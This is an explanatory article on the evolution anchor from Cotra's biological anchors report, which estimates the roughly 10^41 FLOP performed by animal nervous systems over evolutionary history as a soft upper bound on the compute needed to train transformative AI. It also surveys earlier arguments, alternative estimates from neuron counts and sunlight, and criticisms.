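# The evolution anchor: the computation of natural selection as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives

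## What the evolution anchor is and where it came from

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, and modern humans. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use it as a reference point for the computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) system. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated this total at about 10^41 arithmetic operations. She wrote the report as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

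Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, and the evolution anchor is a rough estimate of how much computation animal brains performed in the process. If engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did, that amount should be enough for them too. Cotra thought they would probably need much less. The anchor therefore serves mainly as a soft upper bound: most of one's probability should fall on requirements below it, although nobody has proved that it is enough.

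### Transformative AI and the compute to train it

Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. As an example of change on that scale, she describes the world economy growing by about 30% a year instead of 3%. She defines transformative AI only by its effects, though Scott Alexander guesses in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 essay on the report, that such a system would have to be about as smart as a human.

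Today's AI systems acquire most of their abilities in training, a long series of small adjustments, each of which requires some arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

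Estimates in this field are so rough that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The estimates for a human life (10^24 FLOP) and evolutionary history (10^41 FLOP) differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, the most of any training run in 2019 by Cotra's account.

Nobody can describe the design of a transformative system in advance, so forecasters instead estimate how much computation it would take to train one. Because computation has a price, they can then estimate when somebody will be able to pay for that much. In 2020 a dollar bought at most about 10^17 FLOP, and the price was falling. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, therefore treats compute as a concrete proxy for timing in its visual guide to Cotra's report. Plausible estimates of the required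 compute span so many orders of magnitude that a single best guess is not very useful, but limits are easier to defend. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it very useful. An upper bound at least lets a forecaster say that after a certain date, a shortage of compute will no longer be a good reason to expect no transformative AI.

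Compute could still be the wrong thing to count. Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Evolution's computation is more plausibly relevant than the Moon's size, since evolution did produce intelligence. But Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a layman's summary of the report, points out that besides compute, training requires researchers, experiments and, perhaps hardest of all, a way to set up the task so that a system can attempt it a huge number of times.

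### Two kinds of search

Natural selection searches an enormous set of genomes for ones that perform well, and machine learning does the same with possible settings of a computer model.

Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Suppose one moth in a thousand is dark and the rest are pale, in a population that lives on soot-blackened trees. Offspring have the colour of their parent, and birds overlook enough dark moths that each leaves 1.1 surviving offspring for every one a pale moth leaves. The ratio of dark to pale then grows by 10% each generation, and after a hundred generations about 93% of the moths are dark. Dark moths become common because birds eat more of the pale ones, without anything having to work out why dark wings help.

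Machine learning starts from a model with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a measure of the model's error. A rule then changes the parameters repeatedly to reduce the error. For example, a model might predict a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by a single parameter, w, which starts at 1. For a 2-kilometre ride that cost 6 euros, the model predicts 2 euros. If the measure of error is the squared difference, (6 − 2w)², its slope at w = 1 is −16, so raising w lowers the error. A downhill step of one tenth of the slope brings w to 2.6 and the prediction to 5.2 euros. The next step brings w to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3, and the prediction to 5.84 euros.

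This procedure is called gradient descent, and in a large neural network it adjusts billions of parameters at once. Karnofsky gives the example of a network that receives a million photographs, each labeled "dog" or "cat", and slightly changes its internal wiring after each one so that the right answer becomes more likely on similar pictures.

The slope gave the direction in which to move w. Natural selection has no such slope. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and their effect shows only later, in how much the organism reproduces. This difference is much of the reason for treating evolution's computation as an upper bound. Programmers can also work without slopes by using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random variants of a program, scores them, and keeps or recombines the best.

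Evolution also differs from a training run in that it produced an animal that itself learns. Researchers call the search for a learning system the outer loop, and the system's own learning the inner loop. For humans, the outer loop is evolution and the inner loop is a lifetime. In AI, the outer loop is human research and the inner loop is a training run. The evolution anchor is the sum of neural activity over all the lifetimes in evolution's outer loop.

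### The idea before 2020

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) and its later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and intelligent animals likewise show that intelligence is possible before people have built it. Moravec noted that vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) evolved large brains separately, from a common ancestor with only a primitive net of nerves. He took this as a sign that intelligence is easier to construct than people sometimes assume. More generally, he held that designing something as good as what evolution has produced cannot be impossibly difficult.

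Moravec also used the analogy to argue that AI lacked computing power. Flight with a weak engine is very hard, he wrote, but with enough power "a shingle will fly". He estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match nervous systems at what they do best, and he thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. He based this comparison on the computation of a working brain and did not count the computation that went into evolving it, which the evolution anchor adds.

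Within weeks, someone at Stanford objected in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). The file bears the initials JMC, so the writer was presumably the AI pioneer John McCarthy. He replied that the ideas of the time were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough. He and Moravec agreed that machine intelligence was possible but disagreed about whether the obstacle was hardware or ideas.

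The philosopher David Chalmers endorsed the evolutionary argument in *The Singularity* (2010), although he thought the main obstacle to AI was ideas rather than hardware. His version has two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. Evolution has no intelligence of its own, so people, who can plan, should in principle be able to do the same much faster. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case. He allowed that one might resist it by holding that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. His argument included no estimate of computation, and he distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from hardware.

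Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that earlier writers had treated as one. The first is that creating intelligence cannot be extremely hard, because blind evolution did it, and engineers may then do it by any method they like. The second is that engineers could run evolutionary algorithms on computers fast enough to repeat what evolution did. For the second argument, they estimated that rerunning a billion years of neural evolution in one year would take a machine capable of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total, a range that includes Cotra's later figure.

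The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16 FLOP/s. At the pace Shulman and Bostrom cited, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century of progress would add fifteen orders of magnitude and reach only the bottom of their range. They expected that engineers could avoid much of natural selection's waste, but could not say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They also argued that our own existence may be weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because any species able to consider the question will find that evolution produced it, however improbable that was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

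### Cotra's six anchors

Shulman and Bostrom's paper treated the computation of evolution as an amount that engineers would have to supply or find a way to reduce. Cotra used it as the top of a scale of compute estimates. Her report grew out of discussions with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. She circulated it in July 2020 as a work in progress and asked people not to share it widely. Its central question was how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The year matters because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance each year.

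Cotra answered with six hypotheses, each starting from a biological quantity. Three concern a neural network that performs about ten times as many operations per second as the human brain. They differ in the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before feedback shows whether it did well. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word of a text, but might be years for running a new company. The table lists the six hypotheses in order of the computation they require, with the median requirement under each and the probability she assigned to it.

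| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one human brain from birth to about age 32, scaled up because machines learn less efficiently. | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | The compute to train the brain-scale network if feedback typically takes about half a minute of experience. | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The compute to train a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, on feedback that takes years. | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
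| Medium-horizon network | The compute to train the brain-scale network if feedback typically takes about nine hours. | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The compute to train the brain-scale network if feedback typically takes about a year. | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans. | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that the requirement exceeds all six. According to Alexander, Cotra combined these weights with assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

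The evolution anchor is the highest of the six anchors, and the one Cotra had thought about least. Taken literally, it means that the architectures and training methods of 2020 were only about as efficient as natural selection, and Cotra was sceptical of that. Karnofsky argues that the evolution analysis is very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error. Alexander doubts that evolution's total computation is relevant "except as an extreme upper bound".

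The 10% weight is Cotra's probability that the requirement falls in the region of evolution's total. It is low partly because she thought less computation would be enough. All six weights sum to about 90%, which was her confidence that the evolution anchor or a hypothesis requiring less computation would prove sufficient. She thought one could defend 75% instead, but she did not see how anyone would defend 50% or less, though she granted that she might be missing some arguments.

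## The argument, premise by premise

The argument for treating evolution's computation as a ceiling has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It did so with a finite amount of computation, which people can estimate.
3. A comparable search would probably succeed again.
4. Human-designed learning is at least as efficient as natural selection.
5. The same amount of computation would therefore probably be enough to train a transformative AI system.

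### What would support or defeat each premise

Shulman and Bostrom regard it as well established that evolution produced human intelligence. When they restate Chalmers's version of the argument, they specify that evolution did so "mechanically and non-miraculously". This matters because only a process that follows physical laws gives any reason to expect the same result from a machine. Refuting the premise would require showing that human intelligence depends on something besides such a process.

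The computation was finite, because a finite number of animals lived for a finite time. Estimating it also requires deciding what to count. Cotra counts the brain activity of all animals with neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists two assumptions behind this choice: that this activity captures what it took to develop human intelligence, and that a number of FLOP can represent it. Population counts, neuron counts and computer models of single neurons help with the estimate. But it would be far too low if much of the relevant work happened outside nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum, who argues that some developments relevant to AI are older than neurons, since the way genomes are organised already helped evolution to search. They also point out, however, that engineers can skip much of early evolution. For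 example, computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells.

A single success is poor evidence of how often a comparable search would succeed. The premise is more plausible if similar abilities evolved separately in several lineages, and less plausible if human ancestry includes a step so improbable that it never happens on most planets with life. In that case, Shulman and Bostrom note, engineers might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to produce intelligence reliably, which would raise the computation required by many orders of magnitude.

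The efficiency premise is that engineers need no more computation than natural selection needed for the same task. Researchers can test this on abilities that both animals and machines have acquired, such as recognising objects. It would count heavily against the premise if trained models failed to acquire an ability that evolution produced, however much computation engineers added. Cotra describes one way this could happen, in which training always gets stuck at poor solutions that no small adjustment improves.

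The four premises concern human intelligence, but the conclusion concerns transformative AI, so the argument also needs an assumption connecting the two. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Cotra's approach treats human-level intelligence as roughly equivalent to transformative intelligence, and assumes that transformative intelligence takes no more computation to develop. This link could fail if, for example, a human-level system cost so much to run that hiring people remained cheaper. It could also be stricter than necessary. Shulman and Bostrom think AI is unlikely to be uniformly human-level, because software is already superhuman in many fields, and a system with uneven abilities might transform the economy before it matched people at everything.

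Doubts about separate premises add up. Suppose someone assigns 90% to the claim that a comparable search would succeed again, 90% to the efficiency premise, and 95% to the link between human-level and transformative AI. If these are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 77%. Cotra's figure of about 90% also covers methods that need less computation and might succeed for reasons unrelated to evolution, so it can't be calculated by multiplying the premises' probabilities. Even if human evolution was a freak event that no rerun would repeat, a much larger version of an existing language model could turn out to be transformative, and 10^41 FLOP would then have been more than enough. Refuting a premise therefore removes a reason to believe the bound, but it does not show that the requirement is higher.

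### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

The two arguments that Shulman and Bostrom distinguished have the same first two premises and then part ways.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | Evolution produced human intelligence. | Evolution produced human intelligence. |
| Shared premise | If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. |
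| What each adds | If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will then probably do it before too long. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the optimisation that natural selection performed. |
| Conclusion | Engineers will before long produce human-level machine intelligence. | Evolutionary algorithms will before long produce systems with human-level intelligence. |

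In Shulman and Bostrom's "non-hard" case, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In the opposite case, workable designs are so rare that only one planet in 10^1000 develops it. Both versions of the argument need evolution to have been non-hard, so both fail if the truth is close to the second case.

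The argument from problem difficulty risks assuming its conclusion when it infers what engineers can do from what evolution did. Chalmers justified this step by saying that people can plan, but that supports it only if planning helps with this problem, which is what a sceptic about AI doubts. Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone with enough of this optimism doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for natural selection.

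The argument from evolutionary algorithms avoids this problem because it depends little on engineers' ingenuity. Its extra premise is about the speed of computers, which people can measure and extrapolate, but the premise looks false for the foreseeable future. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that anyone could reduce the required computation enough to make it true, and concluded that one has to rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

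Cotra's argument takes a quantity of computation from the second version but, like the first, lets engineers use any method. It claims that engineers need no more computation than natural selection did, rather than that the problem is not extremely difficult for them. This claim is less circular, since experiments can compare the two kinds of search. Some circularity remains, because experiments can only use tasks that machines have already learned. Anyone who extends the results to human-level intelligence is assuming that the unsolved task resembles the solved ones.

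### What "soft upper bound" means

Let C be the smallest amount of compute with which researchers could train a transformative system, given the algorithms of a stated year, a few years to work out how, and whatever data and training environments they need. Nobody knows C. An amount B is a hard upper bound if C is certainly no larger than B, and a soft upper bound if that is likely enough to plan around.

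For the evolution anchor, B is about 10^41 FLOP, the year is 2020, and the probability is Cotra's 90%. A lower probability would make the bound softer, and at 50% B would be the median of the forecast rather than a bound. Cotra's claim is also limited to what researchers could work out. In a passage that Ahuja and Schmidt quote, she says only that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, if they had as much training data as they wanted and an amount of computation between a human lifetime's and evolution's.

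Better algorithms can reduce C but do not make the bound invalid, because researchers in 2030 can still run the algorithms of 2020 if they find nothing better. The bound does not show how far below B the requirement lies, but even a very generous bound can still affect a near-term forecast by changing how the probability is spread. Suppose a forecaster with no other information divides the probability evenly among the orders of magnitude between today's training runs and B. If there are twenty, each gets 5%. If B is twenty orders higher, each gets 2.5%, and the chance that the next few will be enough falls by half.

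### A lock with an unknown combination

A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. Someone who tries them all in order will open it by the 10,000th try, so 10,000 is a hard upper bound on the number of tries needed. Fewer may be enough. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a person can set the dials one at a time and finish within 40 tries. The bound of 10,000 still holds for the clicking lock, but it greatly overstates the work.

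Evolution did not try every combination. Shulman and Bostrom cite Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. Even a piece of DNA only 100 letters long has about 10^60 possible sequences, too many for a search of that size to have covered. To get a bound like the lock's, we would need a list of all the designs to try. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* argues that nobody knows how to specify a space of architectures that contains a suitable one and can be searched efficiently.

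The evolution anchor is more like a case where a burglar has already opened a lock with an unknown number of dials. He tried combinations at random, without keeping track of them, and succeeded on try 3,000. A second burglar using the same method is as likely to need more tries as fewer, so with no other information, he should expect only about a 50% chance that 3,000 tries will be enough.

The second burglar's chance of success rises quickly with more tries. If every try has the same small chance of success, p, and the first burglar needed T tries, then the second burglar's chance of failing in kT tries is about e^(−pkT). Averaged over the possible values of T, this chance is 1/(k + 1). With 30,000 tries, k is 10, so the second burglar's chance of success is 10/11, or about 91%.

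By the same reasoning, a rerun of natural selection with the original amount of computation would have about even odds of finishing in time, even if the first run was typical. The history of life involved many steps, which probably makes the total computation needed more predictable than if it had depended on a single lucky try, but the odds at equal effort stay even. Most of the confidence in a 90% bound must therefore come from the efficiency premise. A method ten times as efficient as natural selection is like the burglar with 30,000 tries.

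The calculation fails if the first success was a fluke. Suppose the lock has six dials, and so a million combinations, and a thousand burglars each make up to 3,000 random tries on locks of this kind. Each burglar has about a 0.3% chance of success, and would need about 2.3 million tries for a 90% chance. On average, three of the thousand succeed. If newspapers report only successful burglaries, readers learn of three locks that opened within 3,000 tries and may wrongly conclude that this many is usually enough.

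Shulman and Bostrom quote a similar example from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even if one of the locks would take a million years to pick on average, the successful attempts spend only around 0.2 or 0.3 hours on it. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how hard such a lock is from the time a successful attempt took. If human evolution was a lucky run of this kind, an ordinary run could need vastly more computation than 10^41 FLOP.

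### What the bound leaves open

The bound concerns how much computation would be sufficient, so it does not predict which method will succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, attacked forecasts of this type in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a satirical dialogue with imagined versions of the forecasters. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that several passages in the dialogue give the impression that Cotra's report assumes transformative AI will come from modern machine learning. A different method that needed less computation would still be consistent with the upper bound.

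Another problem is that the computation evolution performed may differ from the computation needed to simulate it. Evolution had the real world "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it, but engineers repeating the process on a computer would also have to simulate bodies and surroundings at some level of detail. Critics of the anchor do not draw this distinction explicitly, according to Ahuja and Schmidt, who spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence might evolve and then gave up. One reason was that such an estimate would rest on speculation about what evolution might have needed, which defeats the purpose of starting from what actually happened. The distinction matters less if engineers can train a system without anything like a natural environment, as the efficiency premise permits.

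Turning a bound on compute into a bound on a date also requires an estimate of how fast the computation can be done. For example, ten thousand tries take less than six hours at one every two seconds, but 27 years at one a day. Epoch AI's summary accordingly treats the compute requirement and its affordability as separate questions. Karnofsky combines the two on his blog, Cold Takes, where he predicts that requirements as high as the evolution anchor will probably become affordable this century, provided models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the rates Cotra estimated.

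Those rates can be badly wrong even if the bound is right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 follow-up to Alexander's essay, compares forecast and actual growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's forecast implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, whereas Epoch's later data showed 10.7 times. The evolution anchor is eighteen orders of magnitude above the 10^23 FLOP used in the largest training run of 2019. Effective compute would grow that much in about 32 years at the slower rate and about 17.5 years at the faster one, if either rate could last that long.

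Both calculations also assume that people will know what to do with the compute once they have it. Lin thinks the difficulty of specifying a space to search could undermine the evolution anchor as a bound on timelines. People may have enough compute for a huge number of tries and still fail if they cannot specify that space.

### A bound that holds whether biology is efficient or not

Yudkowsky raised a related objection in his essay. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, progress depends on new paradigms, and expecting current methods to reach transformative AI with enough compute is like expecting Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to match GPT-3 if it ran on a vast computer. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Carl Shulman and "Vanessa" (apparently the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy) replied in the comments under the essay that new algorithms mostly follow from new hardware, because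 researchers soon find the best way to use more compute when it becomes available.

One of the comments, apparently Kosoy's, derived an upper bound from this model of progress. If biology uses the best algorithm for its level of compute, engineers will match its performance once they have the same amount of compute, since they too will soon find the best algorithm. If biology's algorithm is a poor one, engineers will find a better one and match its performance with less compute. Biology's compute is enough in both cases, so the bound doesn't depend on how efficient biology is.

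The argument assumes that researchers will quickly find the best algorithm, where "best" means the best among those that people are able to discover. According to a footnote in the comment, it also assumes that evolution found nothing outside this class. If evolution did, the first case fails, because biology has the best algorithm and engineers have enough compute but no way to find that algorithm. The comment was an attempt to spell out someone else's model. The commenter thought that the model could justify biological anchors as upper bounds, but did not see how it could justify the brain-scale network anchors, which received most of the weight in Cotra's report. Those anchors extrapolate from present algorithms, which might soon stop improving with scale.

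It is also unclear which of biology's quantities should serve as the bound. The comment mentions the computing power of a working brain, the computation of one lifetime and the computation of evolution, and observes that AI had already passed Moravec's threshold for the brain without reaching human level. The argument is most convincing for evolution's total, because an engineer who starts without the brain's learning algorithm is in a position more like evolution's than a newborn child's. Evolution's total includes the computation used to find that algorithm, at least for the part of the search that took place in nervous systems, while the brain's computing power and the computation of one lifetime do not.

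## How much computation evolution used

Cotra estimates how much computation evolution used by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the combined computing rate of all the animals alive at a typical moment. Other writers have counted neurons instead of animals, or started from the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Their results run from about 10^37 to more than 10^51 FLOP, mostly because they disagree about how many operations to count per neuron and how much of the sunlight to include.

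### From nematodes to 10^41

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumes that the first nervous systems appeared around when animals split from other complex life. TimeTree, an online database of when lineages diverged, dates that split to about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

To estimate the rate, she starts from a blog post on how many wild animals are alive today and infers that animals with very few neurons do roughly as much computing in total as the animals with the largest brains. She takes nematodes, a phylum of small worms, as typical. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she uses 10^21. The best-known nematode, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, or connections between neurons. She assumes that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per synapse per second.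 Her figure for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, gives a similar ratio.

The calculation is then:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, so humanity today computes nearly as much as all the nematodes. But the population has only recently grown this large. Shulman and Bostrom say there were fewer than ten million people before agriculture, who together would have performed at most 10^22 FLOP/s. A million years at that rate adds only 3 × 10^35 FLOP, about three millionths of the total. Tiny animals account for almost all of the evolution anchor, which is why Cotra treats the average ancestor as a worm.

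Most of these animals were not our ancestors. Nematodes are a side branch, and at any time only one species among a great many was ancestral to humans. If that species had a trillion worm-sized members on average, our ancestors would have performed only 10^32 FLOP. But this figure leaves out every lineage that did not produce human intelligence, and if there is no way to predict which lineage will succeed, a search has to include all of them. Other species, as predators, prey and rivals, also made some brains more useful than others. For an upper bound, it makes sense to count all animals, as Cotra does.

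Because the estimate is a product, the total changes in proportion to each input. Time matters least, since even counting only the last ten million years, roughly since our ancestors split from those of gorillas, would lower the total by a factor of only about thirty. The operations per worm matter most, because they depend on how closely one models each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans*. The least demanding models that Shulman and Bostrom mention take about one operation per neuron per second, while a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which realistically reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million.

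| Input | Cotra's value | If lower | If higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10^16 seconds | Last 10 million years: 3 × 10^39 FLOP | A billion years: 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Animals alive at a time | 10^21 | 10^20 animals: 10^40 FLOP | 10^22 animals: 10^42 FLOP |
| Operations per animal | 10^4 FLOP/s | 300 FLOP/s: 3 × 10^39 FLOP | 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s: 4 × 10^45 FLOP |

Cotra assigned a probability distribution to each input, and then allowed for the chance that researchers would need less computation than evolution used. This last factor has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, so 10^41 FLOP is the middle of a very wide range. She expected that more research could easily improve the inputs. When she compared evolution with AlphaStar, she used a rate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25, which would lower the total to about 3 × 10^40 FLOP. At either rate, AlphaStar's whole training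 run equals less than a tenth of a second of evolution. GPT-4's training run, which Ahuja and Schmidt put at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, equals a few seconds.

Cotra also suspected that the count was too low, because it leaves out the cells that preceded true neurons and because simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. But she also thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations, which was a reason to lower the estimate. She left the estimate unchanged, calling this "an easy fudge" to make up for the omissions. The 10^41 figure therefore depends partly on two corrections of unknown size roughly cancelling out.

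### Replaying a billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom's range for replaying evolution in a year depends on what the computer has to simulate. In an evolutionary algorithm, testing the variants usually takes the most computation. To test a variant for intelligence, a computer would plausibly have to simulate how the variant's brain develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of organisms. This choice makes a large difference because bacteria and other prokaryotes have no neurons, and 4 to 6 × 10^30 of them are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects.

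A fruit fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons, an ant's 250,000 and a honeybee's nearly a million, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gave a total of 10^24. They raised the total tenfold, to 10^25, to account for birds, reptiles, mammals, tiny crustaceans and other animals. Before agriculture, the human population had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

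Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year requires running a billion times faster than real time. The required rate of computation is 10^25 neurons, times 10^9 for the speed-up, times the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second. Multiplying this rate by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total. A slower simulation would need a lower rate but the same total.

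| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate for a one-year replay, FLOP/s | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

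The top of Shulman and Bostrom's published range, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, agrees with their inputs, but the bottom seems to be three orders of magnitude too low. To reach 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take only a thousandth of an operation per second, or about one every seventeen minutes, and all the models they describe need more than that. They may have made a mistake or an adjustment they did not mention. With 10^34 as the low end, the total runs from 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, so Cotra's 10^41 is no longer inside the range but just below it. The correction also strengthens their pessimism about hardware, since after a century of growth at the pace they cited, computers would still be a thousand times too slow for the least demanding replay of evolution.

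The low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is close to Cotra's figure partly by coincidence. Her 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count, but her 10^4 FLOP/s per worm gives each neuron about thirty times more computation than their simplest model does. Cotra also leaves out insects. At her rate per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^24 insect neurons would add about 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s and raise her total to roughly 4 × 10^41 FLOP. This change is small compared with the ten orders of magnitude between the simplest neuron model and the most detailed one.

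Which model is right depends on the purpose. A neuroscientist studying how a current spreads through a cell needs the compartments, but an engineer only needs enough detail for the simulated brain to do what the real one does. Joseph Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) includes a method that takes the engineer's approach, estimating the FLOP/s required to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to replicate its performance on tasks. That favours the models in the table that need less computation, though nobody knows how little computation a model can use before it loses something that matters.

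### A limit from sunlight

Computation needs energy, so the Earth's energy supply limits how much computation evolution can have performed, whatever a neuron does. The limit comes from Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case. Erasing it reduces the disorder in the memory, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder, in the form of heat. The minimum energy is

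E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Operations that a computer can reverse escape the limit, but ordinary computing erases bits all the time.

Wolpert (2016) extended this reasoning from single bits to organisms, deriving the minimum free energy an organism needs to turn its sensory inputs into actions. He ended by discussing how the flux of sunlight limits the rate at which life on Earth can process information. Ege Erdil, who has worked at Epoch AI, applied the same idea to the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps.

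Erdil starts with the 4 × 10^24 joules that the Earth receives from the Sun and radiates back into space each year. At 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so this energy could erase at most about 10^47 bits a year. He then reduces this figure in four rough steps.

| Reduction | Orders of magnitude | What remains per year |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K. | 2 | 10^45 erasures |
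| Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. | 2 to 3 | 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP |
| Real systems use much more energy than Landauer's minimum. | 4 to 5 | 10^37 to 10^39 FLOP |
| Most of the energy does not go into evolution. | 2 to 3 | 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP |

Over a billion years, this comes to 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP. Erdil chooses 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 in total, which is towards the high, more cautious end of the range.

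The human brain provides a check on Erdil's reductions for erasures per FLOP and for inefficiency, which together come to six to eight orders of magnitude. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), notes of Carlsmith's conversations with a physicist, puts Landauer's limit for a brain with that power at about 10^22 erasures per second. Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is seven orders of magnitude lower, so Erdil's two reductions are about right if Cotra's estimate is.

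Erdil discussed the bound in a forum post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Jacob Cannell, who has written about the energy efficiency of brains, objected in the comments that a floating-point operation or a synaptic signal can't be compared with the flip of a single switch, because each consists of many smaller operations and a real computer spends most of its energy on the wires between its switches. Erdil agreed that his bound was very loose, but thought that correcting for this would change the answer by about five orders of magnitude, which he had already included. He also thought that a loose bound is easier to justify for a poorly understood physical process.

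Even a loose bound helps to judge the higher estimates. If all the sunlight reaching Earth over a billion years went into computing at the theoretical minimum energy, it could power about 10^54 bit erasures at 300 K. At 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, that is 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's highest total, 3 × 10^51, falls within that range. Nervous systems received only a tiny part of the sunlight's energy, so they cannot have performed that much computation. The figure measures how much computation it would take to simulate neurons in great detail, which can be far more than the neurons themselves perform.

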